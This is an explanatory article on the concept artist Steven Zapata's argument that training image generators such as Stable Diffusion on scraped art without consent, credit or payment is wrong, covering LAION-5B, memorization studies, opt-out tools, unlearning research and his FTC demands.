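# Steven Zapata on scraped art, consent and image generators

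## Who is Steven Zapata, and how did image generators come to use artists' work?

Steven Zapata is an American concept artist, illustrator and drawing teacher who argues that companies act unethically when they train image generators on artists' work without consent, credit or compensation. An image generator is a model that produces a picture from a written description. Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E were the well-known ones when Zapata made his case in 2022 and 2023. Image generators learn from training data, which consists of very large sets of captioned images. Developers have gathered much of this data by scraping, which means collecting material from websites automatically and in bulk.

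The dispute is largely about permission. Zapata wants an opt-in rule, under which a developer may train on a work only if someone with the right to do so gave permission first. An opt-out rule would let the developer train on the work unless someone objects, so it would leave in the work of people who never hear about the matter. In the United States, the companies argue that their training is fair use, a doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted work. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for the original.

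Steven Zapata has worked as a concept artist, designing the characters, places and objects of games and films before anyone builds them. According to his biography in the US Federal Trade Commission's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Creative Economy Staff Report* (2023), he had twelve years of experience in commercial design, illustration and art education. He had contributed to the game *The Elder Scrolls Online* and the Disney film *Noelle*, and had designed for theme parks and exhibitions, including Warner Bros. World in Abu Dhabi, the Harry Potter studio tour in London and the USA Pavilion at World Expo 2020. He also taught design and storytelling at Art Center College of Design in Los Angeles, where he had studied. After about a decade in commercial art, he turned towards online teaching, according to a fuller biography published with his TEDxBerkeley talk, *The problem with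 AI-generated art* (2023). In 2019 he started a YouTube channel, mostly about drawing and the mental difficulties of keeping at it.

Professional artists can hardly avoid posting their work online, because clients find them through their portfolios. Zapata told the FTC that most of them put their art on social media and personal websites, where scrapers can reach it.

### From a portfolio page to a generated picture

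Several organisations handle a picture before a generator is trained on it. The best-documented case is LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion image links with captions. The German non-profit LAION released it in 2022, and Stability AI, a London company, used it for Stable Diffusion.

The process starts with Common Crawl, another non-profit, which has copied web pages since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot of around three billion pages roughly every month. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) explains how LAION searched the code of each page in those snapshots for images with alt-text, the short description that screen readers read aloud to blind visitors. LAION used these descriptions as captions, so artists who had labelled their paintings for blind visitors had also supplied labels for machine learning.

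LAION then downloaded the images using about 300 rented cloud machines. Each machine took 10 to 15 minutes to work through a batch of 10,000 links, so together they processed about 12 to 18 million links an hour. LAION threw out images with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 KB of data, along with redundant and potentially malicious ones. It ran the remaining pairs through CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts a picture and a piece of text into two lists of numbers. If the text fits the picture, the two lists point in similar directions, and a score called cosine similarity measures how similar. Schuhmann and colleagues dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all others below 0.26. About a tenth of the roughly 50 billion candidates remained.

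That test checks only whether the caption matches the image, regardless of who made the image or on what terms. Each entry in the finished list has an identifier, the image's web address, the caption, the image's dimensions, the similarity score, and scores for watermarks and for sexual or otherwise unsafe content, but no field for the artist or the licence. An artist's name appears only if it was already in the caption or the web address. Captions that include artists' names are one way a model can learn to associate a name with a style of painting.

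LAION published LAION-5B as a list of links, without the images. That description is accurate but can mislead, because LAION had to download the images to choose the links, and anyone who wants to train a model on the dataset has to download the images again.

Then comes training. Stable Diffusion belongs to a family called diffusion models. The training program takes an image (in Stable Diffusion's case a compressed version of it), adds random noise, and has the model estimate what noise it added, given the spoiled image and the caption. In symbols, training reduces the average of

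$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise, $x_t$ the image after noise of strength $t$, $c$ the caption, and $\epsilon_\theta$ the model's estimate. After each batch of images the program adjusts the model's internal numbers, written $\theta$, so that the next estimate is a little better. Over a very large number of rounds the model picks up which visual features go with which words.

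When a user types a prompt, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains, using the prompt as it used captions in training. It does not look anything up in LAION-5B at this stage. Whatever it retains from the training images is stored in its internal numbers, so nobody can simply delete one artist's contribution afterwards.

In *The End of Art*, the video essay that set out his case, Zapata gives a much shorter version of this and says he is no machine-learning expert. He mistakenly says that Common Crawl gathered the images, when it supplied the pages and LAION fetched the images. The error doesn't affect his main point, which is that the mathematics will change from product to product, but a model's abilities depend on the pictures its makers train it on.

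### LAION-5B, its backers and its afterlife

The full list has 5.85 billion entries: 2.32 billion with English captions, 2.26 billion in more than a hundred other languages, and 1.27 billion where software could not identify the language, often because the caption was just a product or place name. Schuhmann and colleagues estimated that it was more than twenty times the size of any other public English collection. They wanted an open collection because OpenAI and Google had trained on private ones of hundreds of millions or billions of images, and outside researchers could not inspect or repeat the work.

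Stable Diffusion's developers used the English part of the dataset and two selections from the whole. One selection contained 170 million high-resolution images. The other, LAION-Aesthetics, contained 120 million images that a scoring program had rated as attractive, and professional illustration probably scored well.

LAION had little money. According to *LAION Roars*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, it paid its server fees with crowdfunding, a 2021 donation of unstated size from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and between $9,000 and $10,000 from Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI. Zapata says Stability AI played a larger part and paid for much of the processing power behind the dataset. Mostaque's donation alone does not support this claim, though Stability AI may have given more. The non-profit and the company were still financially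 linked, and Zapata uses that link to accuse the industry of data laundering, which means having research bodies gather data for commercial use.

Schuhmann and colleagues themselves strongly recommended using LAION-5B, as it stood, only for academic research, and advised against using it in deployed systems without careful study. They said the dataset was unfinished and models trained on it might be biased, but did not mention copyright in that warning. Their paper appeared in October 2022, two months after Stable Diffusion was released, and in it they presented Stable Diffusion as an example of what the dataset is good for.

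In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B included links to child sexual abuse images, and LAION took the list offline. It published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. The clean-up dealt with illegal material, but artists still had not agreed to have their work included.

LAION-5B was open to inspection. Artists could type their names into the website Have I Been Trained and see whether their pictures came up, which is how many of them learned about the scraping. Midjourney had released nothing about its data when Zapata recorded his essay, and he expected more companies to keep quiet about theirs once they saw how the public reacted. A year later he complained to the FTC that OpenAI had released DALL-E 3, its newest generator, without disclosing the training data or offering a way to search it. FTC staff also cited research that found some developers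 had become less open over time, which fits his prediction.

Lawmakers have since required some disclosure. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required makers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative systems to post a high-level description of their datasets, including whether these contain copyrighted material. Neither law requires companies to list individual works, so an artist may learn from such a summary that a developer scraped the web but not whether it took her pictures.

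### His statements, 2022 to 2023

Zapata's earliest and fullest statement is *The End of Art* (Zapata, 2022), a video essay he published on YouTube on 17 October 2022, less than two months after Stable Diffusion's public release. He talks for more than forty minutes over footage of himself drawing. He goes through the usual defences of the generators: that they only collect references as artists do, that they are just another tool, that artists can move into storytelling, and that open-source versions will restrain the companies. Much of his anger is directed at other artists, who he thought were far too ready to tolerate the generators.

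Zapata was calmer when the American business radio programme Marketplace interviewed him for *Text-to-image AI tools are taking the internet by storm* (20 January 2023). Three artists had just filed a class action against Stability AI, Midjourney and the art-sharing site DeviantArt, and Getty Images had announced a suit in Britain. Zapata had spoken flatly of theft in the essay, but he told Marketplace that the legal questions fell into "gray areas" and that the answer on fair use might differ between countries. His ethical complaint was still that nobody had asked for consent, given credit or paid, and that the systems should have been opt-in from the start.

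The drawing teacher Stan Prokopenko also recorded a long conversation with Zapata and Karla Ortiz, a concept artist who took up the same cause, for *AI Ethics, Artists, and What You Can Do About It*. On 10 March 2023, Zapata gave a half-hour address to a campaigners' conference, the *AI/ML Media Advocacy Summit Keynote*.

On 4 October 2023, Zapata spoke at a public online roundtable on generative AI and the creative professions, held by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices. Three commissioners gave remarks, and twelve participants made short statements and then took questions. Zapata represented the Concept Art Association, a group for artists in his field. His main demands by then included opt-in and compulsory disclosure of datasets. In a December report on the roundtable, FTC staff wrote that training on protected work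 without the creator's consent may count as unfair competition, and that conduct can break the commission's rules even where other laws allow it. They also conceded that many of the speakers' concerns lay outside the commission's jurisdiction.

The choice of speakers drew criticism. The Fashion Law's *Snapshot*, a trade-press account of the report, says Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, objected that the FTC should hear from many different sources before it publishes a report on the "creative economy". She thought creators should have a voice, but preferred the US Copyright Office's listening sessions that spring, which included people with differing views. Chris Sprigman, a law professor at New York University, counted eleven creators or their representatives among the twelve witnesses. The twelfth spoke for open-source programmers who objected to AI training on their code,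 so nobody represented the people who build the models.

The complaint is fair, and the staff partly admit it when they call their collection of quotations "by no means a complete representation" of opinion. The report is good evidence of what Zapata said and asked for, but much weaker evidence of how common the harms are, since none of the participants had reason to dispute them.

Zapata's last known argument about image generators is his TEDxBerkeley talk, dated 12 October 2023. The summer 2024 episodes of the *Steven Zapata Art Podcast* are about colour and life drawing. He was therefore describing the first widely used generators, before any court had ruled on whether training them was lawful.

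### What he does not argue

At the start of the essay, Zapata says he has "no problem" calling AI images art and expects some of them to move him deeply. Among the claims he sets out to rebut is the reassuring idea that a machine will never match an artist's soul. He expects the systems to get very good, so better pictures from later models don't weaken his case.

He also heatedly rejects the label of Luddite. He was making digital pictures before he was ten, used Photoshop at thirteen, and bought a virtual-reality headset for sculpting. He objects to image generators because he regards them as a replacement for artists, not a tool for them. Even so, he told Marketplace that individual artists may use the generators however they like, and that an ethical version would offer every benefit people hope for from the technology. By that he means a consent-based generator trained only on public-domain,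 openly licensed or voluntarily supplied work. Zapata says he would contribute his own images if somebody built one.

One passage in the essay is hard to reconcile with that offer. Zapata says that even if machines did use references just as people do, we should keep art-making for beings who can enjoy it. Anyone who accepts this has reason to object to the consent-based generator too.

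## Why does Zapata say that training on scraped art is wrong?

Zapata made his case over an essay, an interview and a public statement, and never set it out step by step. Put in order, it has four premises:

1. An image generator can do what it does only because of the artists' work in its training data.
2. The developers did not ask the artists, credit them or pay them.
3. The generator then competes with those same artists in the same market.
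4. If we accept this, any company can do the same to any other trade.

Zapata concludes that the training was wrong. His conclusion also depends on a premise he treats as obvious, that it is wrong to use someone's work without their permission to build something that competes with them.

Most of the disagreement is about that unstated premise, because the first three also apply to a human art student. She studies other people's pictures without asking or paying the artists, and a few years later she competes with them for jobs. Hardly anyone thinks this is wrong, so Zapata has to explain why a generator is different.

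### Consent, credit and compensation

Consent, credit and compensation are separate demands, and a developer can meet one while failing the others.

In autumn 2022, the illustrator Hollie Mengert found out that Ogbogu Kalu, an engineering student in Canada, had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 32 of her pictures, according to Andy Baio's interviews in *Invasive Diffusion* (2022). Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small new set of data. It took Kalu about two and a half hours and cost less than $2. Anyone could then download the model and type "holliemengert artstyle" to get pictures in something like her style.

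Kalu had wondered whether to name the model after Mengert, and did so because he didn't want to seem to be hiding her influence. Mengert said the name bothered her most. She thought the model had picked up her brush textures and colours, which she called the most superficial part of her art, but had missed the expressions and characters. People were now using a model with her name on it to make pictures she disowned. When Kalu heard this, he renamed the model and added a note that she had no connection with it. Two days later he released another, trained on 40 images by the comic artist James Daly III.

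Mengert would have refused permission, but she couldn't have granted it for all the pictures, because some belonged to clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House. Zapata told the FTC that almost every commercial artist signs work-for-hire contracts, under which the client owns the copyright. These contracts can give a company every legal permission it needs without the artist's agreement. An artist could work for Disney for 25 years, he said, and the studio could then train "a free and tireless replica of you". That artist would have been paid for the pictures, and might have a screen credit, without ever having agreed to the replica.

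Payment doesn't make up for the lack of consent either. Zapata wants companies to pay affected artists a backdated fee for each generated image, but the model would still be trained on work by artists who would have refused at any price. Other artists would agree without being paid. *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 459 artists, and 51% said they needed no compensation but cared who profited from their work. The most common single answer on payment, at 23%, was that the artist did not need to profit but did not want for-profit companies to profit.

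Consent is more important than credit or payment because an artist who can refuse can also require either one before she agrees. Being credited or paid doesn't give her the power to refuse.

### Don't people learn from references too?

Zapata gives two answers to the argument that image generators learn much as people do. One is that even if they do, art-making should be kept for beings who can enjoy it.

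Zapata said in his Marketplace interview that if another artist studies his work and reaches his level, that person may take jobs from him, but he is still happy to see them. He knows how hard the journey was and that it was worth making for its own sake, whereas a generator makes no such journey and enjoys nothing.

This reason for treating the two differently is weaker than it sounds. A human rival who takes a commission costs him the same fee as a machine would, and an artist who hated competitors would still have no right to stop them learning. The point better explains why artists let each other learn freely. If the custom exists because learning is good for the learner and brings up the next generation of artists, a company can't simply claim it for a machine that gets nothing from learning.

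An obvious objection is that image generators are meant to benefit their users, not the machine. Kalu wanted to make comic books, and would have needed years to do it alone even if he could draw. Zapata admits that this is one of the few arguments for AI art that he finds compelling. He replies that people want their story to matter as well as to exist, and that nobody will notice it in an endless stream of generated ones. That prediction may turn out to be true, but Kalu could still enjoy making his comic. So the benefit to users has to be weighed against the artists' complaint, and the student's example doesn't show which matters more.

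A commenter on Baio's article gave a reason that Zapata doesn't use. The commenter argued that people can't help taking in what they see and couldn't function otherwise, while a developer chooses to collect pictures for a purpose and could choose not to.

Kalu's defence was that nobody can copyright a style. Artists have good reason to want that to stay true. Zapata teaches drawing, and his students could hardly learn if they had to get permission for every influence. If styles could be owned, studios might also use work-for-hire contracts to claim their illustrators' styles. Zapata objects to training on the pictures themselves and to how artists' names are used, and neither objection requires anyone to own a style. Even if anyone may paint like Mengert, it isn't obvious that they may also put her name on the tool. Zapata told the FTC that companies often encourage users to ask for particular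 artists' styles by name, and that many of the results end up online with those names attached. A client who searches for an artist may then find "a freely downloadable AI copycat" instead. Karla Ortiz, the concept artist, said at the same event that people had used her name in prompts thousands of times.

Kalu also pointed out that a 4-gigabyte model trained on more than 100 terabytes of images could not be storing the originals. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, put Stable Diffusion's training set at 160 million images, which leaves about 25 bytes for each, enough for a short phrase. Counting the whole English part of LAION-5B leaves less than two bytes per image. Probably no user would notice if any one illustrator's work were removed from the training set.

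This is a good argument against large individual payments. It is a much weaker argument against the first premise, which is about artists collectively, because without all their work the generator would have learned little about what illustrations look like. A small contribution also doesn't remove the need to ask the artist's permission. And individual contributions can differ widely from the average. Mengert's model depended on one person's 32 pictures, and even the general models retain some images far better than others.

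### "Perfect theft"

Zapata also objects that machines can replicate references exactly, while people can't. He says you could hang a hundred Michelangelo drawings around your board and still fail to draw like Michelangelo, and that anyone who manages a good copy of a Vermeer has earned it. In his view, a generator lacks these "balancing constraints". It can perfectly achieve any effect it is "sufficiently trained on", and he calls the result "perfect theft" on a mass scale.

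This is a claim about memorization, which means that a model stores a training image closely enough to reproduce a near-copy. Nasr and colleagues published the best-known test of it in January 2023, three months after the essay. They found the 350,000 images with the most near-duplicates in Stable Diffusion's training set, and used the caption of each to generate 500 pictures, 175 million in all. Normally the same caption gives a different picture every time. If at least 10 of the 500 came out almost identical, the researchers suspected a memorized image and compared it with the original. They counted it as extracted if

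$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}\le 0.15$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two pictures written as lists of $d$ pixel values. The distance runs from 0 for identical pictures to 1. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG moves it by about 0.02.

They extracted 94 images by this rule and 109 when they judged by eye, or about one in 3,200 of the images they thought the model was most likely to reproduce. Of the extracted images, 58% were photographs of a recognizable person, 17% were products for sale and 14% were logos or posters, so only about a tenth were other art or graphics. The model reproduced images mostly when the training set held at least 100 near-copies of them, but the search began with duplicated images, so it was bound to find them.

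Google's unreleased generator Imagen did worse. It had memorized 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images the researchers tried, and 3 of 500 unusual images that occurred only once each in its training data. The same search in Stable Diffusion found none among 10,000 unusual images. Imagen's three are more worrying for an artist than the 94, because a portfolio piece is more likely to be an unusual picture that appears once than a stock photo repeated across many shops.

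Later researchers found that strict matching misses many copies. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, described "template" copies, where most of a training picture comes back with one part changed. He got them even from systems whose makers had removed duplicates. Many come from online shops, which paste thousands of designs onto the same photograph of a T-shirt or a living room. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, tried 108 ordinary product phrases on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of these, 43 produced at least one copied template, for a total of 67 templates. "Blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced the face of a real person. Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and Midjourney 6.1 copied less, but Yarkoni and colleagues still recognized some of the sources.

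The model can produce some of these images without a prompt. In *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, Sharma and Martiniani (2026) partly covered a picture with noise, had Stable Diffusion 1.4 clean it up without a prompt, and repeated this thousands of times. The picture would drift and then settle. One run settled on a room with a yellow chair and stayed there for more than 2,000 cycles. A reverse image search traced the room to a template that art sellers use. Other runs ended in stock photographs and watermarks. Kalu says that the originals aren't stored in the model. This is right for most images but wrong for these, at least if "stored" means that the model can produce them again.

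The most recent numbers suggest that close copying is rare even under conditions that favour it. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) used 1,826 prompts already known to trigger 61 memorized images in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Only 39 of the outputs, or 2.1%, were pixel-level copies, and they came from just five images. Mostly the model reproduced the layout. Majhi and Bagchi also trained small models on different numbers of tiny pictures and took 500 samples from each. The number of copies fell from 483 with 100 training pictures to 103 with 500, 2 with 1,000, and none with 2,000 or more. Training the 1,000-picture model three times as long raised its copies to 24.

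Developers can also reduce copying after training. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) explains that particular words in a prompt tend to trigger it. When Majhi and Bagchi added four random words to each prompt, the number of images they could confirm as typically copied fell from 36 to 11.

Any of these counts could be too low. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that a model may have memorized things that a given extraction method can't recover. Still, "perfect theft" overstates the findings if it describes what generators usually do with an artist's picture. Zapata's sentence is close to the truth with the qualifier "sufficiently trained on", since repetition and long training do produce copies. But a model seldom trains that much on an ordinary illustration that appears once or twice among hundreds of millions of images.

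Zapata also overstates the contrast between image generators and people. Anyone can copy a picture perfectly by saving the file, but he compares the machine only with people copying by hand. Image generators are new in that a user can get a near-copy without knowing it, as the person who asked for a blue T-shirt would.

This doesn't undermine the four premises, because none of them is about copies in the output. Even if a generator had never memorized any pictures, its makers would still have used the artists' work without asking. But one of Zapata's two reasons for distinguishing a generator from a student becomes much weaker, so he has to rely more on the other.

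### Dance Diffusion and the view from ten years earlier

Zapata thought Stability AI showed what it really believed by how it treated musicians. He reads out an article about Dance Diffusion, a music generator from a team within the company. According to the article, the team used only copyright-free and voluntarily provided recordings, for three reasons: diffusion models are prone to memorization, copyrighted training data could lead to legal trouble, and the team wanted to honour artists' intellectual property while meeting the music industry's strict standards. Zapata asks his listeners to replace the word "music" with "art". He thinks the company acted in bad faith towards visual artists, and that it could trample them because they were less likely to sue.

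Fear of lawsuits alone would reflect badly on the company, but it wouldn't show a moral double standard, because a company that is careful with whoever has the better lawyers is applying no moral standard to either group. The other two reasons are harder to reconcile with treating the groups differently. Respect for artists' property covers painters as much as musicians, and Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model too, with the same tendency to memorize. The company could have a technical excuse, though. If the music collection was much smaller, copying would have been a more serious risk, as the experiments with tiny pictures suggest. The wording may also be the article's and not the company's.

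The comparison is decent evidence that people at Stability AI knew of another way to build a generator and used it where they expected resistance. It can't prove that scraping is wrong, because someone who thinks training on any published work is harmless could say the company was needlessly cautious about music.

Zapata asks his listeners to imagine it is ten years ago, before image generators existed, and to judge two plans for building one. One developer will use copyright-free and donated art, while the other will scrape billions of images without consent or payment, and with no way to remove any of them afterwards. He thinks everyone would call the first plan sensible and the second insane.

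The exercise is useful because it removes the feeling that what has already happened must be acceptable. But it is biased against scraping, because Zapata lists the harms of scraping and none of its benefits, and assumes that people would like a generator trained on the donated collection about as much. Search engines were also copying pictures in bulk ten years earlier, and many artists wanted to be found that way. However, search engines send visitors to the artist, while Zapata expects generators to send them elsewhere. The scraping plan seems outrageous largely because the resulting generator would compete with the artists.

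### Are artists losing work?

Jiang, Taylor and Agnew surveyed 378 professionals between October 2025 and January 2026 for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026). Four in five said they were competing with generative AI. Ninety percent said it had reduced their opportunities to earn, and 75% said it had made their jobs or client base less secure. 54% reported a fall in income, while 43% reported no change. A third said clients or employers now expected work sooner. One art director reported being fired.

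The sample probably leans towards artists with bad experiences. Jiang and colleagues found 35 people through a professional convention and trusted contacts, and the other 343 through social media, after checking portfolios or similar evidence. They told people that the survey was about effects on the workplace, and acknowledge that this may have attracted those with strong complaints. Almost all respondents (99%) disliked generative AI. In the earlier survey by Lovato and colleagues, 62% of artists called it a threat, 45% called it a positive development, and 22% said both. The two surveys used different questions and sampled different groups, so some of the gap may reflect real change or differences between professionals and other artists. More than half of Jiang and colleagues' respondents lived in the United States, and all the figures are self-reported rather than taken from records of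 earnings or commissions.

The survey is good evidence that many working artists have lost opportunities, but it isn't a reliable measure of what share of the whole profession has. The comments suggest that the losses depend on the customer. One illustrator's publishing clients enforced a ban on generated images, while advertisers were more relaxed about them. Another artist said the spread of AI pictures had brought in more customers because people cared about handmade things.

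Even a well-measured loss of income wouldn't be enough to establish Zapata's conclusion. A generator trained with artists' consent could take the same commissions, and photographers once took work from portrait painters without wronging them. His third premise matters in combination with the second, because developers used the artists' own labour to build a competing generator and gave them no say in it.

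That link also makes the precedent worrying. On Marketplace he predicted that approval of scraping would open a legal loophole "in every market that these systems come to". The forecast gives visual artists too large a role, since companies were training language models on scraped text before Stable Diffusion came out. His argument is stronger as a point about consistency, because anyone who says that illustrators have no complaint needs to explain why a translator or a composer would have one.

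Voice actors already faced this problem in 2023. Tim Friedlander, who heads their American association, told the FTC that a New York actor's employer had let them go after three years, saying it had enough of their audio and would now make a synthetic version of their voice. The company didn't have to scrape anything, and if it owned the recordings, it may not have needed the actor's permission either.

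## Why does he want opt-in, and would it work?

When Zapata recorded *The End of Art*, artists had no way to keep their work out of Stable Diffusion. Stability AI had just responded to criticism by promising an opt-out. Zapata said this sounded like a step in the right direction, then gave his reasons for distrusting it.

His main complaint is that an opt-out comes too late. It applies to future models, and most people won't think of using it until they find out that an existing model already includes their work. Stability AI had also let anyone download Stable Diffusion, so it couldn't take those copies back. In a 2023 passage reproduced by beSpacific, *The Atlantic* raised a related worry that what current models have learned may carry over to later ones, which could happen if a developer trained a new model on pictures from an old one.

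Opting out also puts the work on the artist. She has to know that the option exists, learn how to use it, and repeat the process for every developer that offers one. Other companies don't have to offer an opt-out. If a developer keeps its training data secret, she can't tell whether she has anything to remove. Zapata told the FTC that DALL-E 3 came with "an inefficient one by one opt-out system" for people who thought their art might be in the training data.

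As a hypothetical example, take an illustrator with 300 works online and 20 developers, each with a form that accepts one work at a time. If each submission takes two minutes, she needs

$$300 \times 20 \times 2 = 12{,}000\ \text{minutes} = 200\ \text{hours},$$

or five full working weeks without pay. If she then publishes ten pictures a month, keeping up takes almost seven hours a month. But if all 20 developers honoured one shared register, the first round would take ten hours, and a setting for her whole website might take a few minutes. Better design could remove most of the labour. It wouldn't help artists who have never heard of the register, or remove pictures from models that have already learned from them.

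### How have the opt-out tools worked?

OpenAI's opt-out form for DALL-E 3 was about as laborious as the example. The Star's *Dall-E 3 is so good it’s stoking an artist revolt* (2023) reported that artists had to upload each image with a description. The concept artist Reid Southen estimated that this would take him months and decided not to do it. He thought OpenAI had built the process to discourage people from removing their work. PetaPixel's *DALL-E 3 Announced, Photographers Can Opt Out of its Image Training Data* (2023) reported that the opt-out covered only future models.

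The search site Have I Been Trained did better than Zapata had feared. He linked to it under his essay but urged caution, because it also offered to sign artists up for a future opt-out product and he had no idea what it would be. Spawning, the company behind the site, passed the opt-out requests on to Stability AI. Spawning's *In the EU, Opt-outs Are the Way Forward*, from early 2024, announced that Stability AI had removed the opted-out images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 3 and Stable Cascade. Spawning was Stability AI's partner, so its announcement is not independent confirmation.

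Few artists had used Have I Been Trained themselves. By March 2023 Spawning had opt-outs for about 80 million images, according to Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023), but only about 40,000, or one in 2,000, had come through the site. The rest came through platforms such as ArtStation and large rightholders such as Shutterstock. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology compared the 80 million with the more than 2.3 billion images in Stable Diffusion's training set, a ratio of about 3.5%, and argued that far more images would have stayed out if developers had had to ask permission. That is very likely true, although many of the other images are product photographs and similar pictures, whose makers may not mind.

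The most widely used tool, robots.txt, is much older than image generators. It is a short text file on a website that lists which parts of the site crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, may visit. Crawlers can ignore it. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 203 artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Three quarters of that group said they would probably use it after reading a brief explanation. Among the 38 artists who had their own website and already knew about robots.txt, 27 had not used it, most often because they didn't know how. The researchers recruited through artists' professional networks and online groups, and most respondents had already taken some step to protect their work from AI, so artists in general may know even less about robots.txt.

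Liu and colleagues also examined 1,182 artists' websites, which they found through the member lists of an animation union and the Concept Art Association, the group Zapata represented at the FTC. Over three quarters of the sites used one of eight hosting services. Only the paid version of Wix let artists edit robots.txt directly, and none of the artists using it had done so. ArtStation, which hosted a fifth of the sites, gave artists no control over the file. Squarespace had a single switch for turning away AI crawlers, but only 49 of its 293 artists had used it, even though 97% of survey respondents had said they wanted some way to block crawlers. Because a single switch is about as easy as an opt-out can get, this gap is good evidence for Zapata's point about awareness.

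AI crawlers obeyed opt-outs more often than artists expected. Liu and colleagues set up two websites whose robots.txt files disallowed AI crawlers and monitored them for six months from September 2024. Nine AI crawlers visited, and seven obeyed, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers and the one from Common Crawl, whose data LAION had used to find images. ByteDance's crawler read the file and ignored it. Of 23 third-party programs that fetch pages for chatbot users, only one reliably obeyed.

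Even a crawler that obeys every robots.txt file can pick up an artist's picture from a fan's page or a pirate site, and the artist can't easily check what happened. An artist interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) said nobody can be certain that a company respects an opt-out.

### Can a finished model forget?

Zapata told the FTC that these AI systems "can't unlearn". He was more careful in his essay, where he wrote that changing the dataset means retraining the model from scratch, at least with the most common techniques of 2022. Retraining without a picture is still the surest way to remove its influence. Machine unlearning refers to methods for removing the influence of particular training data from a finished model with less computation than retraining.

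Much of the recent research on image generators has a slightly different aim, which is to stop a model from producing a particular concept, such as a cartoon character. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) describes one such method. Mutual information measures how much a piece of text $c$ tells you about the picture $x$ that the model will produce:

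$$I(x;c)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x)}\right]$$

Here $p(x\mid c)$ is the probability of the picture given the text, and $p(x)$ is its probability overall. At zero, the text makes no difference to the picture. If a developer did this to an artist's name, typing it would no longer produce pictures in her style. That would help against copycats, but the model could still use what it had learned from her pictures when a user typed something else. According to the paper, its approximations may also weaken the unlearning, and finding every route to an unwanted concept remains an open problem.

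Users can often get round simpler unlearning methods. According to *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026), attacks could still make models that had unlearned a concept by keyword produce the video game character Mario. The paper's own method treats a concept as a range of expressions and resisted three kinds of attack much better. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) addresses verification, which matters because an artist has no reason to trust an erasure she can't check. Zapata's "can't" is therefore too strong now, but researchers are still working on how to erase a concept reliably and prove that it's gone. None of these methods can change a copy of a model that somebody has already downloaded.

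### A standard without a default

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, is trying to agree on a common way to state preferences about AI use. Its September 2026 draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), proposes separate settings for AI training and search. An artist could refuse training and still let clients find her through a search engine. If two statements about the same picture conflict, the refusal applies.

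If nobody has stated a preference, the draft records the preference as "unknown" and doesn't specify what a developer should do. Zapata and the companies disagree about whether to treat "unknown" as a refusal, which is opt-in, or as permission, which is opt-out.

The draft does not yet have the working group's consensus, and it states that it does not ensure that anyone follows the preferences. Enforcement, registries and auditing are outside the group's charter, set out in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*. The IETF lists a companion draft, on how to attach preferences to web content, as expired. A finished standard would make it easier to refuse many developers at once, but Zapata's objection that the next company can ignore the refusal would still apply.

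### The case for opt-out

There are serious arguments for opt-out, and a conference panel transcribed in *A Thousand Times No* (Rendle, Archer and colleagues, 2025) raised some of them. Ali Sternburg, who works for a technology trade association, pointed out that copyright applies automatically to everything people make, and that nobody has a complete record of who owns what. A developer who had to ask first would need to find the owners of holiday snapshots as well as illustrations. Many pictures are orphan works, whose owners nobody can identify or locate. Opt-in would keep these out of training even if their owners wouldn't have minded. Sternburg also argued that removing material costs money and makes models worse.

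Opt-in could be hardest on open research. LAION, a non-profit with little money, could never have negotiated billions of permissions. If only companies with their own picture libraries could afford to train models, the public would have fewer it could inspect. Zapata's proposal to the FTC avoids part of this problem because it applies only to commercial models. Academic researchers could keep using scraped pictures, as long as companies didn't turn the results into products.

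The argument from orphan works is good when a researcher needs particular pictures, for example to study what is on the web. It is much weaker for a commercial generator, which needs a great many pictures but not those particular ones. The US Copyright Office also opposed opt-out in a draft report of May 2025, on the grounds that opt-out conflicts with the basic principle that using someone's work requires consent. The Office accepted, however, that Congress could make an exception.

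Two other panellists doubted that opt-out would work. Thomas Sullivan, a lawyer for copyright owners, said that websites copy his clients' articles and don't opt out, so the clients' refusal doesn't carry over to the copies. Daan Archer, whose company built an opt-out system for music societies, said the company had called 180 AI companies about it and half had not picked up.

### What Zapata asked the FTC for

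Zapata's demands to the FTC went well beyond changing the default:

- Commercial models should use only public-domain work or data that developers have licensed on an opt-in basis.
- Companies should have to disclose their datasets, and the public should have tools to verify compliance.
- Companies should pay a fine for their past practices.
- They should also pay all affected artists a fee for each generated image, backdated for as long as the company has been for-profit.
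- They might have to destroy their current models.

He also wanted new licences to be used for new opt-in models rather than for fine-tuning the existing ones. He wanted regulators to stop companies from profiting from non-commercial research.

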